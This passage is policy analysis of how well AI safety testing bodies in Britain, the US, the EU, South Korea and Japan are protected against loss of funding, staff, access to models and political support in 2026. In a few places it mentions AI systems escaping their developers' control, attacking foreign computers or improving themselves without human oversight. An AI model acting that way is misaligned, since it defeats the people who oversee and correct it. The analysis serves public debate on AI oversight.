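Britain is also turning to AI companies for support. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use advanced AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) values the backing at up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, which the lab can spend on running the company's models. Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access to its models and technical help.

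The lab cannot pay biologists with model credits, so salaries, buildings and laboratory equipment will have to come from the public £100 million or from the philanthropic donations the government hopes to attract. The public money and the credits are also hard to add together, because an AI company sets the price of its own credits, and £100 million of them may cost it much less than that to supply. Nvidia made a similar offer to British AI safety research the same month, pledging $250 million in computing power (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

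Credits do have one advantage over cash, because they can come with access that a company may refuse to sell to ordinary customers at any price. OpenAI's offer, for example, includes its most capable relevant models through a programme for trusted biodefence users. A lab that had to buy everything on the open market might have weaker tools than the ones it was preparing to defend against.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, so ministers will not employ its scientists directly, but it will still depend on the government for cash and on the companies for much of its computing. According to Stan, the announcement did not name a director, site or start date, or say how many years the public money had to last. It also did not explain what would happen if a company stopped supplying its models. This is a realistic risk, because Anthropic had withheld a new model from AISI only a month earlier.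 Google DeepMind may also provide models, and having more than one supplier would reduce the risk, but moving a research project from one company's system to another's takes time.

The companies' role also creates a conflict of interest. The lab's remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse, so its scientists might find that a sponsor's model made it easier to create a dangerous pathogen. They would then have to report that finding while relying on the sponsor's credits for their next experiment. The conflict is milder than it would be at AISI, because the lab's first tasks are detecting outbreaks and developing medicines, not judging its sponsors' products. It would grow if the government later asked the lab to test models for biological dangers.

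### A clearinghouse for AI audits

AI companies mostly test their own models or choose the outside firm that tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to separate paying for an audit from choosing the auditor. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditing firms that met minimum standards. AI companies that opted in would pay a fee, and the clearinghouse would assign each company an auditor.

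An auditor who depends on a client for the next contract has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. If the clearinghouse assigned the work, an auditor could give a company a bad report without losing future business from it. There was a similar conflict of interest with the Navy's castings, where the person who falsified the test results worked for the foundry selling the steel.

Companies have to pay the NRC and FDA fees because they cannot run a reactor or sell a new drug in the United States without approval. AI companies could decline to join the proposed clearinghouse, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out. The clearinghouse would also depend on a small number of leading developers. If five of them paid equal shares, one departure would remove a fifth of the income, and the threat of leaving could influence how strict the audits were. A rule that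 federal agencies buy only audited models would make companies much more likely to stay.

A federal clearinghouse would also be open to the political pressure that the proposal is meant to avoid. The Federation wants private firms to do the audits because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies and partisan influence on them is growing. But the clearinghouse would still decide which firms qualified and who got the work, so a president who controlled it could favour lenient auditors.

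Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would avoid this by having an independent non-profit run a pooled industry fund. This arrangement would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. The AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute managed at first, is a precedent. The plan's weakness is that industry would help define who counts as an independent assessor.

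Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would check the auditors carrying out the independent assessments in a White House accord on AI. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter accreditation, but the problem is real. A government that relied entirely on private AI auditors could lose the ability to recognise a bad audit, much as NASA lost expertise when a contractor took over the Shuttle.

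## How today's AI safety bodies are protected against loss of support

American law requires the nuclear laboratories to assess every weapon each year and gives the director of Naval Reactors an eight-year term. No state AI safety body has a testing duty or a leader protected as strongly. The American and British bodies rely mostly on the goodwill of current ministers, officials and companies, while the European Union's AI Office has strong legal powers.

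### The American centre's money and staff

CAISI, the American testing centre, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Officials could apparently spend less, since Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026. If an expert cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the full amount would employ 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing.

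The centre has also lost leaders quickly. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. The next director resigned after a few months. Since then, other staff have left too, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as its acting director. Running all of NIST leaves little time to recruit AI experts or argue for a bigger testing budget.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might want a stronger federal tester because trusted tests could reassure its customers and weaken the case for separate state rules. Even so, the request shows that the centre had the support of at least one powerful company in the industry it tests.

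### Who the centre answers to

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it lost its director.

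A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. This argument is reasonable, because a test result is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it before a model's release, and a small unit inside NIST is several steps away from the president.

Critics of the move worry that the centre's findings will not be independent. ABC News quotes Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who hopes that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts will do the work. The new arrangement gives those experts little protection. Having two supervisors does not shield the centre from political pressure, because Kratsios and Cairncross both work for the president and can be replaced at will. Naval Reactors also answers to two officials, but its director has a fixed term that can be ended early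 only if both officials agree.

The strength of each argument depends largely on whether the centre publishes its results. If it published them regularly, outsiders could see whether it still reported unwelcome findings about American models. It currently publishes little, so they have to take its independence on trust, and the centre has no record it can use to answer its critics.

### Borrowed access

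CAISI has no legal power to demand access to companies' models. Companies began sharing details with it under a voluntary agreement with the Biden administration, and President Trump's June order also asks them for early access without requiring it.

The White House has more influence over the companies than the centre's legal position suggests. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier in the year, the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Such pressure gives companies good reason to cooperate with federal testers.

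CAISI's access depends on the president's wishes. If a later White House stopped pressing companies, CAISI would be left with voluntary agreements and a small budget. It might also lose access if the White House kept pressing them but gave the testing to another agency.

Regular demand for the centre's work is uncertain for the same reason. It has a role in the administration's plan for testing advanced models before release, and its agreement with the government's purchasing agency could bring more work. Trump persuaded leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact in September 2026. The administration has not said how it will check whether they keep their promises, though CAISSI would be an obvious candidate.

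Staffing is probably the centre's weakest point at the moment. It has lost experts, has no permanent director and may soon be without three senior staff. An order from the commerce secretary would be the quickest way to end the centre. Lutnick re-established it in 2025 without a new law, and a successor could reverse that decision the same way.

### The bills in Congress

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bipartisan bill that would establish the centre in law, so that a president or commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

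The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding. Obernolte called that "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want an argument over money to endanger the bill.

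Over six years, the two figures would come to $120 million and $600 million. Neither is guaranteed, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, which it stopped doing for the Office of Technology Assessment.

The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, but withdrew that amendment too because the right number was unclear. The limit could matter more than the budget. If Congress later raised the centre's funding to $100 million but kept the limit low, the centre could buy more computing and hire contractors without building up its own expertise. Similarly, contractors replaced some of the Pentagon's government testing staff after the Cold War.

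After the committee's vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Roll Call reported that Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a wider draft that would give the centre a statutory basis, set safety rules for the most advanced models, and override many state AI laws. Companies that want a single national rule might back the centre as part of this draft, but legislators who want to keep their states' laws might vote against all of it.

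The FRONTIER Act had even less time. In late August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend the bill and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority in the new Congress, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) describes an industry group that is already lobbying them. A bill that passed committee unopposed has a good chance of being reintroduced, but the centre would go more months without a statute.

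### AISI's place in government

AISI is much better funded. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and says it has long-term commitments. It also has priority use of government computers worth more than £1.5 billion, so its budget understates the resources it has for testing.

The government's June 2025 Spending Review, which plans departments' budgets several years ahead, set aside £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. At £66 million a year, that would last just over three and a half years. On 24 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, which would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60% if spread over three years. The addition is worth more than the total the House bill would authorise for CAISSI over six years.

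HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. It presents this work as necessary for economic growth, because businesses and investors need to trust that the country can manage AI's dangers. AISI therefore has grounds to seek support from the finance ministry as well as from ministers who worry about catastrophe.

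A multi-year plan gives AISI limited protection. The Treasury and Parliament agree its department's funding every year, and a chancellor facing a financial crisis could revise the plan. AISI would then compete for money with everything else the department funds.

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) with no legal existence of its own, so ministers could merge it with another team or give it different work without asking Parliament. DSIT (2026) does not include AISI among the parts of the department it lists as "functionally independent", which are an office that gives scientific advice and a council on regulatory reform.

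Ministers have recently moved two agencies into DSIT. Building Digital UK, which extends broadband to remote areas, became a directorate of the department in November 2025, and the UK Space Agency did the same in April 2026. These mergers may save money and improve coordination, but they also show how easily ministers can change a body's status.

The department that houses AISI may be changing. The House of Commons now has a committee that oversees a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, although AISI's website still said it was part of DSIT at the end of November 2026. A new department could have ministers who care less about AI safety, or it could give AISI more influence over business policy.

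AISI's best protection at present is its closeness to the prime minister, which helps only while he is interested. Its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, addressed their November letter on AI risks directly to him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

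### Hiring rules that depend on urgency

By 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had more than 100 technical staff. It recruited them partly by getting around the civil service's normal hiring process, in which a department must advertise a job, let anyone compete for it and choose on merit. That process is slow, and leading AI researchers are used to starting a new job about a week after applying.

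The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI can hire some staff without open competition. The Commission regulates civil service hiring, and the law lets it exempt a job from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the two organisations tried out "Class Approvals", in which the Commission approves a type of job and a way of choosing people for it, and AISI can then hire a small number of people within those limits.

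In return, AISI has to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hires. The Commission publishes the more senior appointments. It was satisfied enough with the trial to let the department make more of these appointments, and later offered the method to other organisations.

One weakness of the exemptions is that they cover fixed periods, so staff can leave simply because their time runs out. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing as a temporary appointment with approval for 24 months. The Commission received notice in April 2025, so the approval should run out around spring 2027. The person could still compete for a permanent post, but if hiring were frozen at that point, AISI might lose the head of its main activity without dismissing anyone.

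The case for the exemptions also depended on urgency. DSIT told the Commission that AISI had to work fast to meet "an urgent strategic goal" and needed skills that other departments did not have. If ministers stopped treating AI risk as urgent, AISI would still need those skills, but the argument for speed would be much harder to defend. AISI could then lose its fast hiring before its budget was cut.

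Pay is another difficulty. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Chief Research Officer* at £230,000 to £240,000. Its advert for the top job, *Director AISI*, offered only £100,000 to £162,500. Paying a scientist more than the director shows that AISI can depart from normal pay practice for scarce skills, and it filled the director's post within months. But high salaries are conspicuous, and a minister looking for savings might find them hard to defend once AI safety was no longer in the news.

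### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

AISI's money and staff could not protect its access to models. Early in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to AISI first. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Opus 5.5 launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing.

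On 24 September Politico reported that this was because the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. Trump and Burnham had met at the United Nations two days before the report, so good relations between leaders evidently did not prevent the dispute.

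A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. According to Stan, the official added that the developers were American and that Washington treated every new advanced model this way.

The security argument has some merit. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, and each extra organisation with an early copy adds some risk of a leak. The White House also wanted a delay rather than a permanent ban. But a company often releases a model soon after its last tests, so a delay of a few weeks can prevent AISI from testing it before release. AISI may still find dangers after the company has sold the model to millions of people.

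The companies had little reason to resist. AISI could not offer either of them anything as valuable as good relations with the White House, which had already shown that it could restrict who used their products. Anthropic appeared to comply and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report presented the reversal as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their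 models.

The 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, excluding the earlier refusal over Mythos 5.1. The reversal lets companies share models, but they can still refuse, and the White House can make the same request again.

DSIT apparently gave this danger little weight. Its published list of ten principal risks in March 2026, the ones senior managers tracked most closely, included poor skills, major incidents and changes in world politics. It had no separate entry for losing access to AI models, which is AISI's most important vulnerability. The omission is understandable because AISI is a small part of a large department.

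### Would a legal power solve the problem?

The British government soon sought stronger powers. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported on 13 October that the government planned changes to the law and a new way of responding to AI incidents. That month, ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

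A month later, Members of Parliament (MPs) still considered the problem unsolved. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British AI safety. Among them are that there are no legal powers to obtain models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop dangerous activity. A right to test models would fill only the first of these gaps, so if AISI found a serious danger, it would still have to persuade the company to act.

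A British law might also fail when it was most needed. Suppose Parliament required Anthropic to hand over a model and the White House told the company not to. Britain could fine the company or restrict its sales in the UK, but the American government has much more influence over its offices, staff and computers, so most companies in that position would probably obey the American government and contest the British demand.

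Compulsion could also make companies less open. AISI says its close relationships with companies give it early copies of their models and privileged knowledge of how they develop them. A company's engineers may explain a strange test result to a partner but send a regulator only the documents the law requires. Britain could reduce this risk by normally relying on voluntary cooperation and using the legal power only after a company refuses. Even a power that ministers seldom used would help, because companies could no longer refuse without consequences.

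Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. Several other national institutes, including one in the US, already use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI could also help the government set a standard for how private firms check the AI used in power stations, hospitals and other essential services. The national accreditation service could then certify firms that met the standard. This would create regular demand for AISI's expertise even if a company withheld its newest model.

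The suggestion has drawbacks. Ministers would have to widen AISI's job, and its technical staff are already its scarcest resource. If they spent most of their time setting standards for auditors, they might fall behind on the newest models, and their knowledge of those models makes their advice valuable. AISI also faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

Access is AISI's weakest point. The White House removed much of it with a request to two companies, and neither Parliament nor the British government had any say.

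### Brussels, Seoul and Tokyo

The European Union took the opposite approach and began with legal powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in 2024. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission power to supervise general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The Commission can request access to the model for this evaluation, including its source code.

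If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The Act set August 2026 as the start of these powers, so the office has had little time to show how it will use them.

These powers still do not guarantee testing before release. They apply to models that companies offer in the EU, and the office does not have to evaluate every new one. A company could release a model in America first and bring it to Europe months later. It might also decide not to release the model in Europe at all, though that would mean giving up a large market.

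The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent regulator. It had more than a hundred staff by 2025, but they cover the whole AI Act as well as the most advanced models, and they work under officials who also want European companies to adopt AI quickly. The EU sets broad spending limits for seven years at a time, currently through 2027, which makes its budget steadier than most national budgets.

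The Act also requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the office has enough powers and resources. This resembles American laboratory directors' duty to report on their own tools, but is much weaker because the Commission would be judging its own office and does not have to do so every year.

The AI Office's main weakness is probably that nothing guarantees it regular work. The law lets it test models but sets no minimum number of tests. Repealing its powers would require the agreement of the European Parliament and most member states, which would take time and attract attention. The Commission could much more quickly leave the powers unused, perhaps to avoid a trade dispute with the United States.

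South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives it a legal basis. But under the act the science minister "may" run such an institute, so a minister who lost interest would not have to keep it going. Developers of the largest systems must assess the systems' risks and send the results to the ministry. That should give the institute material to study, but it does not give it a right to test the models.

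Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and belongs to a public agency that promotes information technology. Several ministries take part in its work. A 2025 AI law asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties for refusing, so the institute, like AISI, depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

The Korean and Japanese institutes started with far fewer people than AISI, and neither country is home to the companies with the most advanced models, so their access to those models is even less secure than Britain's. Their host organisations offer some shelter, because payroll, buildings and computers would remain if the institute had a bad year. But the hosts could also move the experts to other projects without announcing a closure. Korea's institute could be weakened most quickly if a minister decided not to use an optional power, and Japan's if the ministries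 withdrew their money or people.

### The protections compared

The table covers legal and financial protections only. It leaves out political favour, which currently helps AISI a great deal.

| Body | Statute | Multi-year money | Recurring duty | Independent leadership | Power to obtain models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | No, but a House bill would provide one | No | None in law | No | No |
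| AISI (UK) | No | Partly, through the Spending Review | None in law | No | No, but ministers have proposed one |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, for its powers | Partly, through the EU's seven-year budget | To report on the law and the office, not to test each model | No | Yes, for models offered in the EU |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Yes, but running it is optional | No | None to test models | No | No, though developers must report risks |
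| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | No | No | None in law | No | No |

Independent leadership and recurring testing duties would be the cheapest missing protections to add. A fixed term for a director costs nothing, and a yearly public report on the most advanced models would mostly describe work that AISI already does. These protections may be missing because most of the bodies are young and governments wanted freedom to change them as the technology changed. That was sensible in 2023, when nobody knew what a good test looked like and any tests fixed in law would have become outdated. A law could instead require a yearly assessment and let experts choose the tests.

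The EU's office has the strongest legal protection, but not necessarily the greatest capacity. Britain's AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models without any legal power to demand access to them. If Britain kept its testers and gained that power, AISI would have both the experience and the authority a safety body needs. The EU would have to build up its testing experience, which usually takes longer than passing a law. CAISI is closest to the companies and to the government with the most influence over them, but with $10 million a year it can examine only a small part of what the companies make.

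## Whether an easing race would weaken AI safety bodies or help them

Most AI safety bodies have little legal protection if their political support falls, but an easing of the rivalry between the United States and China might not reduce that support. Support could fall with the rivalry, as it did for NASA, or fear of harm from AI could replace rivalry as the reason for it. The race could also be holding safety work back, in which case an easing would bring testers more money and better access.

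### Rivalry as a source of support

Rivalry can win money for technical work that few voters would otherwise pay for. Kennedy privately admitted that he was not very interested in space itself, and NASA lost 59% of its buying power in the ten years after 1965. An AI testing body could be in a similar position, because many voters have never heard of it and a good result often means it found nothing wrong. A finance minister choosing between testers and hospitals needs a reason to fund the testers, and the threat of falling behind a rival is easy to explain.

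Rivalry also lets a legislator who wants to beat China and one who fears losing control of AI vote for the same testing centre. If the legislators worried about China lost interest, the others might be too few to protect its budget. Federal testers could also get less access to companies' models, because without a dangerous rival, a president would find it harder to justify pressing companies to cooperate.

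The history supports this view less firmly than it first appears to. NASA's budget began to fall four years before the Moon landing, while the race was still on, largely because the agency had finished buying what it needed. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency survived for about seven years after the Soviet Union collapsed. If AI safety bodies followed these examples, their decline might start before the race eased or years afterward.

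Some international rivalry would also continue even if the race between the United States and China eased. When HM Treasury announced new AI spending in October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the planned biosecurity lab would help ensure that "Britain leads the world in AI safety and security". Britain can do well in this contest for prestige because few other governments spend much on safety testing. A minister who cared about that lead would have a reason to keep AISI regardless of US-China relations.

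### Fear of harm as a replacement

The British government has justified its institute from the start by the harm AI could do, a reason that does not depend on which country is ahead. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, covers deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical weapons, and harm to society, such as chatbots that encourage dangerous behaviour. It also mentions experts' concern that people could lose control of advanced systems. In 2025, after the institute changed its name, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

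Fear of AI also gets regular new evidence. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, usually measured by how long a human expert would need. It found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

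2^(12/d)

A doubling time of eight months means growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and five months means a factor of about 5.3. AISI says the strongest models released since February are improving even faster. Politicians would find it hard to ignore AI while each new model could do much more than the last.

The harm can also reach voters directly. In late November 2026, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline. By contrast, few Americans in the 1960s could name a way the Soviet lead in rockets had harmed them personally, which may be one reason so many doubted the Moon landing was worth the money.

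However, frightened ministers may fund things other than testing. The Treasury's October package listed £415 million for AI security, of which AISI received £120 million (29%). The largest sum, £165 million, went to biosecurity, and £130 million went to using AI to defend against cyberattacks and find weak points in important systems. These are reasonable choices, since a hospital needs protection from attackers whether or not anyone tested the AI model they use before its release. But they mean AISI gets only part of the benefit when fear of AI rises.

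Fear can also fade while the danger remains. The Navy's submarine engineers became less careful about twenty years after the Thresher disaster, although a mistake could still have killed a whole crew. Burnham told MPs that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Concern that grew so much in under five months could also shrink quickly, especially if better safety work led to a few years without serious incidents.

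### The race as an obstacle to safety work

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe the opposite worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They separate the dangers of talking about a race, running one, and having someone win it. Talk alone can make governments distrust each other and leave less room to discuss what AI should be for. A real race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety, and a winner could gain dangerous power over everyone else.

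Competition can push even careful developers to cut corners. Suppose two developers each want to test a new model for three months. If one releases early, it may win customers and prestige while the other waits. Each knows this, so both may stop after one month, though both would have preferred that everyone test for three. A public body that asks for more time then looks like an obstacle to its own country's success.

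In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence China was in an all-out race to build superintelligence, and that Americans were using the idea of such a race to oppose regulation and cooperation. If enough officials believe in a race and act on it, they may provoke the other country into joining.

Some recent American decisions fit this account. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters in AI. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office, giving speed as the reason. The White House's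 request that companies withhold new models from AISI is a less clear example because officials gave a security reason, but it shows how nationalism can deprive even an ally's safety body of access to models.

Many people inside the companies also want the option to slow down. An open letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. A company that would accept longer tests if its competitors did the same might find it easier to agree to them once its government stopped treating every delay as an advantage for China.

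But a deal between Washington and Beijing would not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American, from competing with each other for customers and investors. It is also not obvious how an easing would free money for public testers. Private companies pay for most of the race, so if they spent less, the savings would go to their shareholders and not to AISI. The argument is stronger on access, because a president can improve that just by changing what he asks of companies.

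Much would also depend on how the race eased. An agreement between governments could create new work for safety bodies, since each side would want to check what the other was doing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty led to a monitoring organisation that has lasted almost thirty years, even though the treaty has never come into force. A clear American victory would create no such work and would remove the reason for comparing Chinese models with American ones. The victorious government might feel free to test more carefully at home, but it might equally decide there was nothing left to worry about.

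### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The closest thing to an easing of the race so far is the dialogue on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session during the two countries' eighth round of economic and trade consultations, shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

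During that visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's "red telephone". The White House said both leaders had adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

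Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threatened national security. Such a system might cover a model that escaped its developer's control and attacked foreign computers. It would probably not cover one that behaved strangely in a test, even though a warning at that stage would give the other country more time to prepare.

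On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a more ambitious plan, saying he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would give CAISSI, the American centre, a task that depended on cooperation with China, because a government needs skilled testers of its own to judge another country's methods. But a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power station could teach the other side how to do it. Comparing how the two countries design and score tests would be safer than sharing the most dangerous tasks.

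Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and called it very important. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, in the same week as the summit (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The exchange of testing methods was still a plan when Bessent last described it.

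Cooperation and competition have therefore both grown. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from getting worse. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the two leaders left unresolved.

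The dialogue shows that two governments can plan to cooperate on testing while they compete, so safety bodies may not have to wait for the rivalry to end. It can't show what happens to those bodies when a race fades, because this race hasn't faded. The arrangement also depends on Bessent and the trade talks, so if those talks collapsed over tariffs, the AI dialogue could stop too. Even a successful dialogue might bring testers little extra money. NASA flew a joint mission with the Soviet Union in 1975, but its budget stayed far below its mid-1960s level.

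### Did incidents or rivalry bring the money?

British spending in autumn 2026 is a better test of what motivates governments, because ministers announced large sums and gave their reasons. If rivalry explained the spending, we would expect ministers to have talked about beating another country and to have put British AI companies ahead of testing. We would expect spending driven by fear of harm to have come after accidents or attacks.

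The October announcement fits fear of harm better. Concern had grown after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which put pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By late September, several heads of state had jointly called for control of the most advanced models. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Brakel (2026) wanted companies to limit the use of AI to build successor systems (*We must pressure AI companies*). The Treasury cited cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats as its reasons for the security package.

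But the Treasury also wanted to make Britain less dependent on other countries. It added £60 million, equal to half of AISI's increase, to a fund that invests in British AI companies. Narayan said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". This is a form of rivalry, though it has little to do with beating China. Britain had most recently seen the risks of dependence a month earlier, when the US government interrupted AISI's access to new models.

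The burst of attention in late November had more immediate causes. De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, days after the attack on the pensions department. They thought it had become much more likely in recent months that AI would soon improve itself without human involvement. They wrote that, on the current course, AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that they saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

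Burnham responded the next day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree on four principles:

- People can direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
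- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The principle of independent checks could matter most to AISI. If the G20 adopted it, several governments would need people who could test advanced models, and AISI would have work that did not depend on one prime minister's interest. Burnham asked AISI to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The American government opposes G20 rules on AI, which makes a strong agreement difficult, but other members could still adopt the standards on their own.

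Burnham responded mostly with attention and plans. The attack and the letter did not prompt AISI's extra £120 million, which ministers had announced a month before. In his statement, Burnham also cited £500 million from the October Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This sum presumably includes AISI's increase, so adding the two would count it twice.

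The evidence of harm also calls for caution. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but some of the increase could reflect officials looking harder for signs of AI. The investigation into the attack on the pensions department was still going on when he said that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI had helped. AISI's directors, like the heads of the nuclear weapons laboratories, benefit when leaders take their warnings seriously. But AISI's directors also told Burnham that they remained "highly uncertain", which suggests they weren't only seeking a bigger budget.

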